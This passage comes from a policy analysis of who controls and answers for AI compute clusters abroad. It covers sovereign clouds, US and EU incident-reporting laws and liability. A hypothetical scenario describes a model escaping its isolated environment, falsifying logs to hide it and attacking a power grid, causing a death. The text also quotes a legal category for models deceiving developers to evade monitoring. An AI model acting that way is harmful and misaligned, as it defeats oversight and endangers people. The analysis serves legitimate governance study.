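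The managers are less separate from Amazon than the machines are. Stéphane Israël runs the sovereign cloud's operations. Stefan Hoechbauer oversees its governance and compliance, but he is also in charge of AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. AWS also has an advisory board of five EU citizens, three of whom work for Amazon. The board advises the managing directors, and AWS mentions no power to overrule them.

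As in the laboratory's case, a customer's best protection against disclosure is to keep its own encryption keys. AWS also built its servers so that its staff have no technical means of reading what a customer is processing. Neither measure would keep the service running if Amazon switched it off.

Software is harder to divide, because AWS's *Design approach* leaves development with global teams. European staff control the cloud, but presumably most of them didn't write the programs they install. If they can't tell what an update from Seattle does, they are in a similar position to Microsoft's digital escorts, who typed commands they didn't understand. Such an update could disable the accounts of everyone on a sanctions list. The copy of the source code helps only if AWS has enough engineers in Europe who can read it.

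Microsoft's approach to remote access raises the same problem. European staff control operations and access in its Sovereign Public Cloud, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. Microsoft has said that staff in Europe will approve access by engineers elsewhere and watch their sessions live.

AWS has promised that nobody outside Europe will have operational control of its European Sovereign Cloud and that the service will continue if communications are disrupted. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* describes these promises as "high-stakes statements" but helpful, because outsiders can test them. AWS has hired an outside auditor to check its controls. A more demanding test would be to disconnect the sovereign cloud from the rest of Amazon for a month and have European staff find and repair a serious software fault by themselves.

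### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft representatives under oath. Heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the questions concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public services. A senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's explicit agreement. "No," he replied, "I cannot guarantee that, but, again, it has never happened before," as Kunert reported.

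Carniaux described an obligation that the CLOUD Act places on any provider under US jurisdiction. According to ActuIA, Microsoft's representatives acknowledged that the company would provide the data if compelled to. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reported that they also said Microsoft would challenge an American demand for European data. AWS makes a similar promise. It says it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content from outside the United States since 2020, when it began publishing the number of such disclosures.

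The record is reassuring for most customers, but it can't show what would happen in a serious dispute between the two governments. The testimony also concerned disclosure, which a customer may never notice, whereas a stoppage is obvious at once and even perfect encryption can't prevent it.

### What local staff could do if the parent had to stop

Suppose the US government ordered Amazon to shut down its sovereign cloud in Brandenburg. Amazon's executives in Seattle would tell the managing directors in Germany to comply. The company Amazon set up there is a GmbH, whose owner can normally give the managing directors binding instructions and dismiss them. The directors don't have to follow an instruction that breaks the law, and AWS says the two of them must act in the interests of the German company. This duty gives them a reason to object, but it probably wouldn't stop Amazon from replacing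 them.

The directors' position would be much stronger if European law prohibited them from complying. The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions, but it covers only a short list of American measures, mainly against Cuba and Iran. European governments could extend the list, but they might not be able to do so within 90 minutes.

Employees' refusal to comply might not keep data from an American court, since courts can require a parent company to produce data that its subsidiary holds. InfoQ (2026) described an online suggestion that Amazon could tell Washington that its European employees would not comply, but also noted doubts about whether the separate German company would satisfy an American court. A judge who believed that Amazon still controlled the subsidiary could fine Amazon until the employees complied or Amazon replaced them.

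They could probably keep the service running for months if they held out. AWS designed the sovereign cloud to run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. Amazon has promised authorised staff in the EU independent access to the copy of the source code, which The Stack reported was meant to support the service even in extreme circumstances. Hardware would fail slowly. At the hypothetical fault rate used earlier for a cluster of 16,000 chips, the site would lose less than 5% of its processors in its first year without replacements.

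Security updates would be more urgent, because someone could discover a serious flaw in the software at any time and the staff would have to fix it without its developers. The staff's wages might also stop, since customers pay an Amazon company. AWS planned for a loss of connection in which everyone still wants the service to continue, which is a very different emergency from an order by its owner's government.

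An order against one customer would be even harder to resist. The German government would have strong reason to step in if Amazon tried to close a cloud that ministries used, but it might do much less for one foreign official who had lost an account. The sanctions on Khan and Guillou targeted individuals in this way.

In April 2025, Microsoft promised to contest in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations. If it lost, it would arrange for European partners to take over and give them the right to use the backup code stored in Switzerland. A lawsuit would keep the service running only if a judge suspended the order while the case continued.

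These plans cover the cloud but not every model that runs on it. If Anthropic withdrew a model, European cloud staff could keep it running only if they had its decrypted weights and were willing to break the terms under which they received it. But Anthropic's older models kept working in June, so a local engineer with the authority to switch a bank's requests to one of them could have restored much of the bank's service that evening without defying any government.

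### Theft, divided safety decisions and the host government

The Californian laboratory could reply that staff who can run a model without the home office can also steal it. To keep running the model after California had stopped sending the key to the weights, staff in the Gulf would need a permanent copy of the key or of the unencrypted weights. Anyone who bribed or threatened them could then take the model. The risk is greatest for an unreleased model, which no local customer depends on.

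Local control over access could also make misuse easier. A manager in the Gulf who controls access to the model could give an account to the host country's intelligence service, or to a customer that the compliance team in California would have recognized as Chinese-owned.

Divided authority could also delay safety decisions. Anthropic's repair in June involved a new classifier, and an office abroad with the authority to keep running Fable 5 in the meantime could have kept the flawed version in use. Anthropic thought this flaw was minor, but the next one may be serious. Christakis notes that the American order was in substance an attempt to enforce AI safety, and that European authorities would also have been under pressure to act on a credible warning. Letting a host office overrule halt orders would protect its customers from a foolish order but expose them to a dangerous model when the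 order is right.

The case for host-country decisions also assumes that local decision-makers will serve local people, but they may serve the local government instead. In the UAE, the national security adviser controls G42, an obvious choice of local partner. If G42 decided who had access to a cluster, the government would gain far more power over the cluster than a clinic in Dubai would. This objection is weaker in Germany, where independent courts and a free press could expose such an arrangement.

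Defenders of local control can answer that the home state doesn't always serve the public either. Washington cut off hundreds of millions of people in June without publishing its order or its evidence. They can add that keeping an ordinary cloud service running doesn't require access to anyone's unreleased weights. This answer is good for hospital records and email, but much less convincing for a cluster that trains the laboratory's next model. Any staff who could continue that run without California would need to hold the unreleased weights, which the laboratory most wants to protect.

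### Where customers and their governments want different things

A bank that uses an AI model to look for flaws in its software mainly wants a good model that stays available. Its government may prefer that the country depend less on American companies, even if the domestic alternative is worse for some years. The French council called for public bodies to favour European suppliers and for Europe to build its own advanced models. Christakis accepts less dependence as a long-term aim, but argues that giving up American models now would leave European banks and hospitals less able to repair their systems before attackers strike. The Decoder reported that European researchers agreed the withdrawal was a warning but disagreed about the remedy. One of them, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, argued that digital sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency.

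Customers and governments can also disagree about where to keep backups. A government may want every copy of its citizens' data inside the country. When Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, the customers who could move their work abroad fared best, but a strict data residency rule would have made that move illegal.

A customer with confidential files may want to keep them from both the American government and the host government. Local staff can refuse an American request more easily than a lawyer in California can, but the local police can also arrest them more easily. A journalist in the host country might therefore reasonably prefer administrators in another country. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, it matters much less which government the staff obey.

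Clearer limits on the home state's power might help American companies as well as their customers abroad. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign buyers will find it harder to commit to American AI if they think Washington can disable it (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The Atlantic Council article proposed requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a widely used model. Officials would have to send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence.

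Under such a law, the keys and the power to order a halt would stay in the home state. A hospital in Munich would have no say in the decision, but it would know what the home government had to prove and when the order would expire. For the first few hours of a halt, the hospital would still need someone nearby who could switch its work to another model.

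## Who answers for what the cluster does

If a distant company's decision cuts off a hospital's AI model, or leaves a dangerous model running, the people it harms will want someone to explain the decision and make up for it. They can hold a decision-maker to account only if four conditions are met:

1. Knowledge: the decision-maker knew what was happening or could have found out.
2. Power: the decision-maker could have done something about it.
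3. Duty: the decision-maker owed it to someone to act.
4. Consequences: a court, a regulator or some other body can punish the decision-maker or make them pay.

### How distance breaks the four conditions

Engineers in California may not know about a problem at the cluster if staff in the Gulf don't report it. Suppose a technician notices that someone has switched off the smoke alarms in one hall, but the written instructions don't cover reporting such things. The Californian laboratory's engineers learn about the alarms only after the fire. They still meet the knowledge condition for responsibility, because they could have found out by asking. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility by not asking, which the export rules also prevent.

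It is hard to hold anyone responsible when one organisation has the authority to stop a model and another has the means. Suppose the laboratory's duty officer orders a halt, and the cloud company's administrators wait an hour because they doubt the order is genuine. The duty officer can say that the order was prompt and that only the administrators could carry it out. The administrators can say that they had no right to judge whether the model was dangerous. Both are right, and nobody accepts blame for the lost hour. If the contract required the cloud company to stop the model first and check the order afterwards, the company would clearly be at fault for the delay.

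The laboratory's duties are weakest towards the cluster's neighbours. It has a contract with the cloud company, and its directors owe duties to the laboratory itself, but it has promised nothing to a family living next to the site. Anything it owes them comes from the general law on accidents, and as a tenant it can argue that taking care was the operator's responsibility.

Decision-makers escape the consequences of their decisions when they are in one country and the court with the strongest interest in the case is in another. A Gulf court can't reach a duty officer in California, and the chips it could seize belong to the cloud company, which may only have followed the laboratory's orders.

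Someone who has a duty and faces the consequences of failing in it, but lacks the knowledge and power to carry it out, is a scapegoat. A local director with no staff, budget or passwords would be one.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Incident-reporting laws mainly help with knowledge and consequences, because they give the facts to a body that can impose a penalty. Three sets of rules could apply to the Californian laboratory wherever its machines are.

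California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to pass that level. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, with the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, could pass it in about 11 days if each H100-equivalent did 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, the site would pass 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, in about 27 hours.

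AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
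- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Theft of an unreleased model is among the worst things that could happen at a foreign cluster, but the laboratory wouldn't have to report it to California unless someone was hurt. Lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly to include events that could have caused harm but didn't.

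New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories with a shorter deadline. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025) notes. The reporting deadlines are in a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. Like the act, the code applies wherever the provider is based, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The terms in the table come from the two states' texts, including the New York State Senate's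 *S. 8828*, and from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the relevant part of the code.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after establishing it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
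| Both state laws | The developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | A provider that has signed | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Same | Same | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights | 5 days |
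| EU code | Same | Same | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Same | Same | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The EU deadlines start when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The code would therefore cover a theft of weights that California's law leaves out.

The penalties for failing to report differ even more than the deadlines. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE incur about $1 million in capital cost every six hours. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a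 turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

The European Commission has been able to impose these fines through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can also demand documents and access to a model and, in serious cases, ask a company to withdraw the model from the market, but it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". It may not have enough staff to do much more than that. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

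The American duties could also change. No federal statute overrides state AI laws, but a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would limit new state rules on incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

### How OpenAI assigns its reporting duties

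OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC answers for compliance with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU and answers for compliance with the code of practice. Its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

OpenAI's incident response plan sets out how staff judge whether an event is a safety incident, how serious it is and which teams to alert. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Response teams investigate and contain the problem, and the company then works out whether any law requires it to notify anyone. If so, it bases its report on information from the investigation and the repair. With a 24-hour deadline, it would have to report before either was finished.

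Suppose one of OpenAI's models misbehaved at Stargate UAE. The Irish company would owe a duty to the AI Office and could face a fine, but it would depend on colleagues elsewhere for the logs. Its board has oversight but no stated power to stop a job, and OpenAI describes no procedure for resolving disagreements between Dublin and California. Under the code, companies should give enough staff, money, computing power and information to the people they make responsible. If OpenAI didn't do this, the Irish directors could become the kind of scapegoats described earlier.

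OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, is a voluntary commitment, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI designated its newer framework as the document that SB 53 requires. California can penalize a large developer that fails to follow that document, so promises in the newer framework are easier to enforce.

### A power cut near the cluster

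Suppose the Californian laboratory has signed the EU code and sells a model in Europe and New York. It is training an updated version in the Gulf. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, Californian time, the duty officer confirms that the new version has escaped from its isolated environment, falsified its logs to hide the escape, and broken into the local electricity company's network. The surrounding district has no power. The laboratory stops the model within an hour, and power returns nine hours later.

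At noon on Wednesday the laboratory learns from a news site that a man who relied on an oxygen machine at home died during the power cut. The local company's site manager had known since Tuesday, but nobody had asked the manager to pass on news like this.

| Deadline | Who should receive a report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, noon | An appropriate authority, under both state laws | People's lives are at risk without electricity |
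| Wednesday 3 March | The AI Office | Only if the disruption was irreversible, which is doubtful because the power returned |
| Thursday 4 March, noon | New York's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident |
| Saturday 6 March | The AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| Saturday 13 March | The AI Office | The death, counted from the day the laboratory learned of it |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident |

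The laboratory could cover the cyberattack and the death in one European report if it filed early enough. It would then have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The American deadlines depend on a judgement the laboratory has to make on Monday. Nobody is known to have been hurt yet, so the event counts as a critical safety incident only if the model's deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the laboratory decides that it doesn't, the state reporting periods start on Wednesday, with the news of the death, which moves New York's deadline to Saturday and California's to 18 March. The 24-hour duty would then not have applied while the district was dark, when a warning could have saved the man's life.

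The European duty is also uncertain because the AI Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. A company could therefore argue that a local power cut in the Gulf isn't covered, even though none of the triggers in the code requires the death or damage to happen in Europe. The laboratory would be wise to report anyway, since under the code a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

### Whether the host state and the neighbours would be told

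The Gulf state is most likely to hear about the incident through the 24-hour rule. The laboratory must report to an authority appropriate to the incident, which can include a police force or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". The Gulf state's emergency services are the obvious choice for a power cut there, but the wording may also let the laboratory comply by reporting only to the FBI.

The Gulf state can't count on American officials to pass on the later reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may send them to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones, but it doesn't have to share them. The Gulf state would have to rely on its own reporting laws or on a clause in the cloud company's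 contract. The Gulf state's electricity company would know that the power had failed, but perhaps not that an AI model had caused it.

None of the three sets of rules requires anyone to tell the residents. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymous yearly summaries from 2027, so the public won't learn which models were involved (Johnson, 2025). New York's summaries will start in 2028. The dead man's family might eventually find the power cut included in a total that doesn't name any company.

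California's lawmakers chose this secrecy because a detailed report could help attackers or interfere with the response. That justifies silence while the laboratory is fixing the flaw, but it is a poor reason to keep the cause of a death from the victim's family after the flaw is fixed.

The family could also file a report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from the public, and the act doesn't limit reporting to Californians. But the family would have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and they probably wouldn't know that a model had falsified its logs. The state must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's.

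OpenAI's framework doesn't fill this gap. Beyond its legal obligations, the company considers whether other outreach is "advisable", but it doesn't specifically commit to informing a host state or people near a site. It could easily add such a commitment, and if it promised in the framework to warn local emergency services within an hour, California could penalize it for breaking that promise.

### Three arrangements compared

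The laboratory could keep every function at home, as it proposes. It could keep authority at home but give some independent powers to local deputies, such as the shift leader who can stop a job and the inspector who can hold a shipment. Or it could let managers in the Gulf run the cluster and send the finished model to California.

| Condition | All functions at home | Home authority with empowered local deputies | Locally run cluster |
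|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Good about the model, poor about the site | Good about both, if California reads the deputies' reports | Good about the site, poor about the model unless its designers move too |
| Power | California can stop jobs while the link works, but needs help with anything physical | Deputies or California can stop the work; California decides whether it restarts | Local managers can stop and restart the work, and the host state can force them to |
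| Duty | To regulators at home and in the EU; to neighbours only under general law | The same, and deputies can have a duty to warn local emergency services | Mainly to host regulators and local people; the laboratory keeps its reporting duties |
| Consequences | Home courts can reach the decision-makers; host courts can reach only property | Home courts can reach the decision-makers; host courts can reach the deputies | Host courts can reach the managers; home courts can reach the laboratory |

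With everything at home, the laboratory would have stopped the model just as quickly on that Monday, but nobody would have been responsible for warning the district or telling California about the death. A deputy with a duty to call the emergency services could have done both. The deputy wouldn't need to understand why the model had escaped to tell an ambulance service that the power might be off for hours.

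Local managers would probably have known about the man's death first. But they might have missed the falsified logs, and their closeness to the site could delay the American reports. The laboratory is still the developer under SB 53, and it has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the managers work for a separate company and wait a week before calling California, the laboratory could argue that its deadline is a week later.

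Local management also makes the managers answer to host courts, but how much accountability that provides varies by country. If G42 ran the cluster in the UAE and caused the power cut, a local regulator would have to act against the national security adviser, who controls the company.

Empowered deputies meet more of the conditions than either alternative, but Gulf police may arrest a deputy for a decision made in California. The laboratory can reduce this danger by recording who made each decision and matching each deputy's responsibility to their powers. A shift leader who can only stop jobs should answer for failing to stop one, but not for the design of the model.

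### Whether keeping decisions at home makes a company answerable

The usual argument for keeping decision-makers in their home country is that courts and regulators can reach them there. This is largely true, since American courts can punish both the laboratory and its executives, and Congress can summon witnesses who live in the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chips and data centres.

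Staff in California can also speak up more safely. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and tell directors every quarter about the reports made through it. If a protected employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

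Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before passing the act. The technicians in the Gulf work for the cloud company or the local company, so they would probably not be protected. The act also does not cover reports to foreign authorities, so an engineer in California who warned the Gulf police directly would have to rely on other laws.

Home placement therefore makes the laboratory answerable to American institutions. Whether it also answers to the public depends on what those institutions reveal. Incident reports are confidential, and the government never published its June order to Anthropic. A company and its government can both prefer silence, for example if the company ignored a warning and officials approved the project. Journalists and courts may uncover the facts, but only if they know there is something to look for.

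### What people abroad can do

The dead man's family could not sue under either state's AI law. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act creates no private right to sue. It also leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible, which helps a company whose cluster involves an operator, a landlord and a chip manufacturer.

The family could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but the Bhopal disaster in India shows how difficult this can be. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant there killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. Victims sued in the United States, but in 1986 a federal judge in New York sent the case to India, partly because most of the witnesses and records were there. Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million.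 Indian police arrested its chief executive, Warren Anderson, when he visited Bhopal days after the leak, but he got bail, left the country and never stood trial.

The Bhopal case is some reason to keep decisions at home. If the laboratory's engineers direct the cluster from California, the logs and the most important witnesses are there, which strengthens the family's argument for a trial there. If local managers run the cluster, the laboratory can argue, as Union Carbide did, that the case belongs in the country where the accident happened.

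The family could also sue in the Gulf and ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. American courts often enforce foreign damages judgments if the foreign court was impartial and had jurisdiction over the defendant. A laboratory that only rents computing in the Gulf would probably dispute the Gulf court's jurisdiction. Wherever the family sued, it would first have to learn that a model had caused the power cut, but the report explaining this would be confidential.

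### What Washington can see in the Gulf

Keeping decision-makers in the United States lets Washington question them, but officials also need information about the site abroad. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the July 2026 rule on chip exports to the UAE left the US government with "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver in the Gulf". The government had used export licences to impose security and reporting conditions on G42, and it could no longer do so once the company could import chips without a licence. The article also warns that limits on Chinese remote access had depended on those licences, and it finds no new security commitments from the UAE in return for the rule.

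The best reply is that the United States gave up some control over individual shipments in exchange for more control over G42 itself. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company owned mostly by American investors. The article acknowledges that this would give the US government more oversight. If the promise isn't kept, Washington can refuse to renew G42's approval in April. In November, after the article appeared, BIS also limited the renting of computing to Chinese companies.

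This answers much of the concern about China and some of the concern about legal authority, but it does less for visibility. American ownership would let a US court demand G42's records, but only those that someone in Abu Dhabi had kept. A licence can require regular reports from the start. The threat not to renew also weakens as G42 receives the chips it needs. The article's case is therefore strongest for the months before April, when G42 can import chips without a licence and without having become American.

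The article also raises doubts about how impartial Washington would be. It notes that the chip approvals of November 2025 came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The timing gives people in both countries a reason to want a court or Congress to be able to check the administration's decisions, though it doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the approvals.

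### Authority in one capital

Even an impartial government in Washington would not represent the people who live beside the cluster. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government already has legal reach over about 76% of the world's data centre capacity. Each laboratory that directs a foreign cluster from California increases the number of decisions that government can influence. Just Security describes control over computing power as potentially one of the United States' most valuable geopolitical assets in the coming years. For people in the host state, that control means foreign officials they can't vote out may decide what runs next to their homes.

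Concentration has some practical benefits. One regulator that sees reports from many clusters may notice a pattern that ten separate regulators would miss, and a company can't easily play governments off against one another. But one government's mistake can affect every cluster at once, as customers in many countries found when Anthropic withdrew its two models.

Moving authority to the Gulf would spread power more widely, but it might only transfer it from one government to another without giving residents any more say. Residents would gain more from enforceable rights against whoever runs the cluster. The host state could make permission to build conditional on a duty to warn local emergency services, a named person in the country who can accept legal papers for the laboratory, and insurance that pays injured neighbours without making them prove which company was at fault. The laboratory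 could accept all these conditions and still keep its engineers, lawyers and duty officers in California.
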